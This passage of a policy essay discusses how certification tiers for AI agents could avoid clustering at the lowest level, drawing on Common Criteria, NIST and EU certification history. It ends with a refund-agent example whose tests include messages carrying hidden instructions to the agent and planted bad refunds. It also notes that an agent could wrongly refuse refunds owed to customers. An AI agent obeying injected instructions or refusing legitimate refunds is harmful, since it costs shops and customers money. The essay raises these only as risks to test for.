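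Insurance could work similarly, since AIUC would bear losses on the agents it insures. But Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is imperfect because rating agencies did not have to pay when bonds they had rated failed. Which incentive is stronger will depend on how much of the risk AIUC keeps. Insurers have also asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle this quickly. An insurer that excludes losses caused by agents has no reason to offer a discount for a higher tier.

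A few large buyers could matter more than either. Passport authorities and banks are the main reason so many chips have EAL5 and EAL6 certificates. Large banks could do the same for payment agents, because they can afford specialists to write the requirements and they lose money when a payment goes wrong. Office assistants have more buyers, with less at stake in each purchase.

Public incidents can also raise demand, at least for a while. In October 2026 the White House task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Regular reports would let buyers compare tiers by the harm that followed, which is still hard with the Common Criteria. But incidents alone may not be enough, since the British card terminals stayed in use after their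 flaw became public.

The last force has no close parallel in IT security. Some AI developers have already accepted more scrutiny than any rule requires. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described level 1, the shallowest of their four audit levels, as "the peak of current practices". By October METR's evaluators had staff-like access at Anthropic. However, they had this access at an AI developer rather than at an ordinary company that sells an invoice agent, and the developer can withdraw it. Anthropic and OpenAI also have unusual reasons to seek trust, since governments are considering whether to restrict them.

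Large buyers have the best record among these forces. Liability and insurance could affect many more vendors, but only if contracts and insurance policies leave losses with the people who can prevent them.

### The case for a cheap first tier

A crowded bottom tier might not be bad while the field is young. Most agents have never had an independent test of their oversight, and a first test provides a lot of information. Before any tests, the hospital can't rule out that its clerks miss every bad payment. Thirty seeded failures with no misses lower the upper bound on the miss rate from 100% to about 10%, while another 270 with no misses lower it by only about 9 more percentage points.

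The remaining 9 points can still matter. If fraudsters send the hospital 100 invoices a year for $20,000 each, it loses $200,000 a year at a 10% miss rate and $20,000 at a 1% miss rate. That difference could justify the longer test for payments, but probably not for an agent that books meeting rooms.

Requiring tiers could also be premature. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously difficult to design. In the AgentStripes experiment, half of one group of agents changed level when the judges read a different selection of files. If a government made such a level compulsory now, vendors might have to spend heavily on a grade that partly reflects chance. Desai adds that assurance will leave gaps across the market if it is too expensive for smaller developers.

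This is a good argument for having a cheap tier, but a weaker one for leaving it unchanged. Once thousands of tenders require "a certificate", vendors that have the cheap one will resist a higher minimum. The US Defense Department has already suspended its outside assessments because of their cost. If a scheme's first tier is meant to be temporary, its operators would be wise to announce the next minimum, and its date, before most vendors join.

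### What would move the cluster

The forecasts below assume that a scheme for AI agents offers at least three tiers of evidence. Certificates cluster if more than half of them are at one tier two years after the scheme opens. The odds are rough judgements based on the IT record.

| Condition | Where certificates would cluster | Rough odds | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers ask only for "a certificate" | The bottom tier | 80% | Certificates by tier, alongside the wording of tenders |
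| A law, an insurer or a large group of buyers requires the middle tier | The middle tier | 85% | Dates of certificates before and after the rule, and how many vendors go higher |
| A few large buyers of one type of agent bear the losses and write the requirements themselves | The top tier, for that type only | 55% | Certificates by type of agent, with insurance prices and losses at each tier |

In late 2026 the market for agents was closest to the first condition. The best early sign of whether vendors will settle for the minimum would be the share of AIUC-1 holders that meet the optional controls. Buyers can't tell from the badge which holders meet them, so if most do, vendors are less inclined to do the minimum than this forecast assumes. AIUC could publish that share without naming any vendor.

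The effect of a required middle tier is the easiest to predict, since vendors followed the C2 rule and defence contractors mostly waited for their own rule before certifying. But a vendor that can't choose a lower tier may certify a smaller part of its product. To detect this, a registry would have to list the tools, permissions and types of reviewer that each certificate covers. Vendors could also report how many customers still use the certified settings. Certificate counts alone would overstate oversight if, for example, 90% of certificates were at the middle tier but only 20% of customers had kept the settings that the evaluator tested.

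The top tier is the hardest to forecast because it depends on buyers who have expertise and bear the losses. Visa's approval of the British card terminals suggests that expertise alone is not enough. Retesting would also have to be cheap, or vendors might refuse to repeat a top-tier evaluation every few months. If these conditions hold for payments but not for office work, certificates could cluster at two tiers, much as Common Criteria certificates form one group for chips and another for network devices and printers.

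The White House accord will provide some evidence sooner. All six companies will probably name an auditor by the deadline or soon after, since signing a contract is easy. The auditors' assessments are likely to differ greatly in depth. To compare them, outsiders would need to know how long each auditor stayed, what it could see, who paid it, what it left out and whether it was free to publish.

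## Which rules keep the lowest tier from becoming the default?

A certification scheme can stop vendors from choosing its lowest tier by having a single tier, as the American Common Criteria scheme eventually did. Other rules keep multiple tiers but limit where the lowest tier is sufficient, how long a certificate lasts or who pays the evaluator.

### Replacing the levels with fixed requirements

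NIAP, the government programme that runs the American scheme, first tried setting a minimum. It announced that from October 2007 it would accept only products that met a US government protection profile or aimed for EAL4 or above. In early 2010 it largely reversed this policy. According to Route Fifty's *Changes in store for Common Criteria* (2010), NIAP would accept only products that met a US profile, unless no profile existed for the product, in which case the vendor could apply only for EAL2. In 2013 it stopped accepting evaluations based on EALs altogether, according to Black Box's *NIAP certification vs EAL certification for security testing*.

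The main reason was that evaluations were slow and expensive, not that vendors settled for too little. Corsec's *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* describes an "arms race" in which vendors matched or beat their competitors' levels, up to EAL4+, the highest that other countries recognised. Each higher level gave the laboratory more documents to review, which added time and expense, and buyers came to expect the higher level. NIAP wanted quick, cheap evaluations so that more vendors would apply and government buyers would have more products to choose from.

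Corsec thinks most of the early profiles that replaced the levels required about as much general evidence as EAL1, plus specific tests that arguably went beyond EAL2. Corsec sells help with evaluations, so it has some interest in telling vendors the work is hard. NSA guidance limits evaluations to 180 days, whereas an EAL4 evaluation in the mid-2000s could take one to two years.

Fixed profiles also make it harder for vendors to narrow the scope of an evaluation. In June 2011 an industry paper on Common Criteria reform criticized vendors for using their own security targets to draw "very specific boundaries" around what laboratories examined. A product must now match its profile exactly. It must also meet every profile that applies to its core functions, according to atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*. For example, if a product can connect to Wi-Fi but the vendor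 left out the Wi-Fi requirements, NIAP may ask why.

The change had a drawback at the top of the scale. In 2007 the NSA had issued a demanding profile for separation kernels, which are small pieces of software that keep programs on the same computer strictly apart. According to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), Green Hills says its operating system, which runs on military aircraft, is the only product certified to that profile and the only operating system certified at EAL6 or higher. The NSA ended the profile in 2011 because of difficulties with cost, complexity, scale and keeping the assurance up to date on complex commercial computers, according to its *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations*.

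Green Hills and a German competitor, SYSGO, disagree about how much this matters. SYSGO argues that security at high levels depends heavily on where a system runs, which a kernel's evaluator can't account for. It also says that, to its knowledge, nobody had maintained the old certificates. Green Hills replies that its kernel has no publicly listed flaws and that it gives customers current evidence for each new project. Either way, American buyers lost a standard way to ask for an operating system with very high assurance.

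Someone must also write a profile for each type of product. NIAP had 52 profiles and completed 81 product evaluations in the 2024 fiscal year. Writing profiles is manageable for firewalls and printers, which change slowly. Agents that pay invoices or issue refunds are probably common enough to justify a profile, but new kinds of agent will appear before anyone has written profiles for them.

### Grading each part separately

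A scheme that keeps its tiers can at least rate different things separately. Until 2017, NIST's guidelines for logging in to US government services used a single "level of assurance" for both how carefully an agency had checked a person's identity and how strong the log-in was. An agency that wanted a strong log-in therefore also had to collect proof of identity, even if it didn't need to know who the user was.

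The 2017 edition replaced this level with three, which NIST defines roughly as follows:

- The identity assurance level covers how the agency checks who the person is.
- The authenticator assurance level covers the log-in itself.
- The federation assurance level covers how one service passes a log-in to another.

A confidential advice line could now require a strong log-in from users who never give their names. NIST's *Change Log* mentions strong log-ins under a pseudonym as a reason for the split. NIST also points out that the agency then has less sensitive information to protect. The current edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) keeps the split, with requirements for each area.

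An AI agent would receive three separate grades, for autonomy, strength of oversight and quality of evidence. This would avoid the problem with CAGE-1's readiness levels, which combine all three.

Splitting the scale into three adds complexity. Four grades on each scale allow 64 combinations, and vendors will advertise their best grade. Government agencies cope because NIST has them assess their risks and then choose a level for each part, but a small company won't do that. Splitting the scale also doesn't raise anyone's minimum, because a vendor can still choose the lowest grade on all three.

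### Letting the use set the tier

The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act links its three assurance levels, "basic", "substantial" and "high", to the risk of a product's intended use. Only "basic" allows self-assessment. The EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme, offers only "substantial", which covers vulnerability assessment grades 1 and 2, and "high", which covers grades 3 to 5.

Basing the line on how strong an attacker the product must resist is sensible, but "high" covers a wide range. EAL4 normally includes grade 3, while the most secure chips reach grade 5. If buyers ask only for "high", vendors will probably cluster at grade 3.

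Certification under the Act is voluntary unless another EU or national law requires it, and a proposed revision would keep it that way (Cullen International, *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework*, 2026). The European Commission presented the revision on 20 January 2026. It would repeal and replace the 2019 Act (Pingen, *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*, 2026) but keep the three levels (ComplianceHub, *EU unveils major cybersecurity overhaul*). The proposal went to the European Parliament's industry committee, and the Parliament's researchers found a strong case for reform but gaps in the Commission's analysis (Digital Watch, *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*). The 2019 Act applies until a new law takes effect.

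Because the levels are voluntary, whether they matter often depends on purchasing rules. US policy requires commercial security products for national security systems to go through NIAP's programme, according to NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023). In 2010 Route Fifty reported anecdotal evidence that many purchases did not meet such requirements. It also reported that most vendors sold the government only the evaluated version of a product, so civilian agencies got evaluated products without asking for them.

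That benefit would spread less well with agents, because each deployer changes the settings. If vendors decide how risky a use is, they have an obvious reason to call their own agents low-risk, so a threshold should depend on something others can check, such as the most money the agent can pay out in a day.

### Making certificates lapse

A certificate can also come to offer only minimal assurance as the product changes and the evidence no longer applies. Aviation Today reports that in 2019 the countries that recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates limited the certificates' validity to five years. An expiry date is a simple rule, but five years is far too long for an AI agent that changes every week.

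The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added rules about changes. A change is major if it may weaken the assurance stated in the certificate, and the certification body, not the vendor, decides whether a change is major.

| What happens | How the EU treats it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor corrects wording or makes a change that doesn't affect the evidence | Minor change | The certificate stays, with a maintenance report |
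| Many small changes together have a significant effect on security | Possibly a major change | Re-evaluation |
| The vendor fixes a flaw that attackers could exploit | Major change | Re-evaluation |
| New threats appear, but the product stays the same | Possible reassessment | The body confirms, renews or withdraws the certificate, and may issue one with a different scope |

The rule on small changes is especially relevant to agents, whose behaviour can drift through many minor updates. The rule on fixes is awkward because a vendor that repairs a serious flaw must pay for a re-evaluation, while one that keeps quiet about it may keep its certificate for some time. Vendors can have their patching procedure assessed in advance, which should reduce this problem.

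Brundage and colleagues propose faster reassessment in audits of AI companies. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. They would have slow-moving things such as governance checked once or twice a year, new releases reviewed as they happen, and the system's behaviour monitored continuously. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

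The definition of a major update can decide whether the rule works. Suppose a vendor updates its agent every two weeks and each retest takes ten working days. If four of the year's 26 updates are major, the agent spends 40 working days a year at a lower tier. If all 26 are major, the retests take 260 working days, about the whole working year, and the vendor has little reason to seek the higher tier. The vendor might also delay a safety fix to protect its certificate. A short grace period for urgent fixes would reduce the incentive to delay.

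The NSA has a way to check what customers run in its programme for protecting classified data with commercial products. It publishes a reference design, and each government customer builds a system from approved components, then registers it with network diagrams and test results. Registration normally lasts a year, and the NSA sends reminders 120, 60 and 30 days before it ends. A similar register for agents would show whether a hospital had turned off approvals. But the customer does much of the work, and the NSA encourages customers to hire a specialist, which a small clinic might not be able to afford.

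### Disciplining the evaluators

All these rules depend on evaluators who are willing to fail a product. Common Criteria laboratories already need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. According to atsec's *About PPs, CC Technical Communities and ITSEFs* (2012), evaluators take at least two years to train, and a laboratory that has advised on a protection profile has a clear conflict of interest if it then evaluates it. Such requirements keep out unqualified evaluators, but they do less to stop a competent laboratory that wants repeat business from passing a product it should fail, especially if laboratories almost never lose their licences.

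Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards. It would inspect audits and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also use evidence that outsiders find, which the British scheme had no practical way to do.

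They also say payment must never depend on the result, but don't think this is enough, since an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. With so few frontier AI companies, auditors might find it impossible to stay under that limit.

A scheme could instead collect the fees from vendors itself and assign a laboratory to each one, so that a vendor couldn't reward a lenient laboratory with its next contract. The scheme would then have great influence over the laboratories, and Anderson's story of the two encryption products suggests that laboratories may try to please whoever gives them work.

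In Farhi and colleagues' model, publishing refusals can lead sellers to apply only to the lenient certifier. A private register would probably be a better way to stop vendors from trying one laboratory after another. Each vendor would register its application before testing begins, and any later evaluator would see the earlier results. The scheme could also publish how often each laboratory fails products, without naming the vendors.

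The UK's technology department, DSIT, counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes or accrediting firms. It chose to start with professionals and left the other two as longer-term goals, according to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*. Wiggin (2025), a law firm, reports that the government thought the market too young to "develop generalisable requirements to certify organisations".

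This is a reasonable order if nobody yet knows what a good AI assurance firm looks like. A professional who could lose a personal licence may also resist pressure from an employer. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. But certifying individuals doesn't stop a vendor from choosing the most accommodating firm.

The roadmap promised a consortium to develop the profession and a framework of skills. The consortium would also write a code of ethics and recommend paths to registration, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly*. Britain has since changed government, and the official website now marks the roadmap as a publication of the 2024–2026 government. The change doesn't cancel the plan, but ministers who did not write it will decide how much of it to keep.

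### Changing the label

Better labels are the cheapest of these remedies. Under the EU's 2025 regulation, the certification report must include the tested configuration, the assumptions about how people will use the product, the names of the laboratory and any subcontractors and, where relevant to users, the threats the product doesn't counter. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, must publish the security target in English. An outsider could have used such a report to challenge the secret evaluation of the British card terminals.

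However, few shoppers in the label experiments opened the linked details, so the tier should always appear with its scope, its date and the name of whoever did the checking. For example, "Tier 2 for refunds up to $100, tested by an independent laboratory in November 2026" takes one more line than "Tier 2" alone and is much harder to misread.

Self-assessment also needs its own name. Under EU law, a vendor's own declaration is called a "statement of conformity", and only an outside body can issue a "certificate". A scheme for agents could make the same distinction and give self-assessed products no tier number. Otherwise buyers may think "level 1, self-assessed" is only one step below "level 2, certified", even though nobody independent has examined the first product.

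Someone also has to enforce the rules on wording. As atsec explains, contracts between laboratories and vendors let national schemes control the use of their logos and pursue misuse. These contracts bind only the vendors that sign them. The makers of "Common Criteria Evaluated" terminals had never applied to the British scheme, so a scheme also needs legal rights over its name and must be willing to use them.

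### What if small vendors drop out?

The most serious objection to these rules is that a higher minimum may shut out small vendors and leave more products unexamined. The US Defense Department partly accepted this objection when it suspended its outside assessments.

Suppose 100 vendors sell similar agents and have equal market shares. Unexamined agents let through 20% of harmful actions, agents with an easy-to-get certificate let through 10%, and agents with a demanding certificate let through 2%.

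| Rule | Vendors that certify | Average share of harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap certificate | 80 | 12% |
| Demanding certificate only; buyers may still choose uncertified agents | 30 | 14.6% |
| Demanding certificate only; buyers must choose certified agents | 30, which take over the whole market | 2% |

With these figures, the demanding certificate does more harm than good if buyers can ignore it, unless at least 45 of the 100 vendors get one. It does far better if buyers must use certified agents, though prices may rise with 30 vendors instead of 100, and some buyers may go without an agent.

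A high minimum makes most sense where a purchasing rule or law can enforce it and the possible harm is serious. Elsewhere, a cheap first tier is better, provided it is temporary. Shared profiles and test sets would also reduce the cost for small vendors, because they would not have to pay someone to design an evaluation from scratch.

The same problem affects small evaluators. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, warns against setting an accreditation bar that stifles new firms, which may bring better techniques. A new firm could start with provisional accreditation for low-risk agents, as long as the label makes this clear.

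### One agent that pays refunds

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent can pay up to $100 without approval, and only to the card the customer used. A staff member approves anything larger. The agent stops paying for the day once it has refunded $50,000. All these figures are invented.

Large retailers and card companies would first write a profile for refund agents. It would cover every way the agent can give away money, so a vendor could not leave out gift cards if its agent also issues them. The tests would include false claims, repeated claims and messages with hidden instructions to the agent.

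The daily limit would then set the tier. Below $10,000 a day, the shop could test the agent itself and publish a statement with no tier number. From $10,000 to $100,000, it would need tier 2, with 300 planted bad refunds and an independent evaluator. Above $100,000, it would need tier 3. The limit would count all of the shop's refund agents together, because otherwise ten agents with limits of $9,000 each could pay out $90,000 a day without an outside test.

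A single shop would find it hard to justify the cost of the evaluation. If it gets ten fraudulent requests a day for $40 each, reducing the miss rate from 10% to 1% saves it about $13,000 a year. Across a vendor's 200 such customers, the saving is about $2.6 million a year. The vendor should therefore pay for the main evaluation, through the scheme, and spread the cost across its customers. Each shop would then need only a short test of its own staff and an automatic check that its settings match the certified ones.

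The shop's label might look like this:

| Item | What the label shows |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4.2; refunds to the original card; at most $50,000 a day |
| Autonomy | Pays up to $100 alone; staff approve larger refunds |
| Oversight | Stopped all 300 planted bad refunds; miss rate probably below 1% |
| Evidence | Tier 2; tested by a named laboratory that the scheme assigned |
| Valid until | 3 May 2027, or the next major change |

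A new customer greeting would count as a minor change and a new model as a major one. After a model change, the evaluator could rerun the software tests overnight and repeat the staff tests only if the approval screen or the mix of requests had also changed. An agent that failed would drop to a lower tier the same day.

In the weeks before Christmas, the shop might want to raise the daily limit to $150,000. Its tier 2 certificate would not cover the new limit, and the register would show this as soon as the setting changed. The shop could pay for a tier 3 evaluation, which it should have started months earlier, or keep the old limit and hire temporary staff to handle the requests beyond it.

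These rules mostly protect the shop's money. Customers can also lose money if the agent refuses refunds they are owed, and the shop may not mind much. The evaluator should therefore include genuine requests among the false ones, and the profile should limit how many genuine requests the agent and the staff may refuse.
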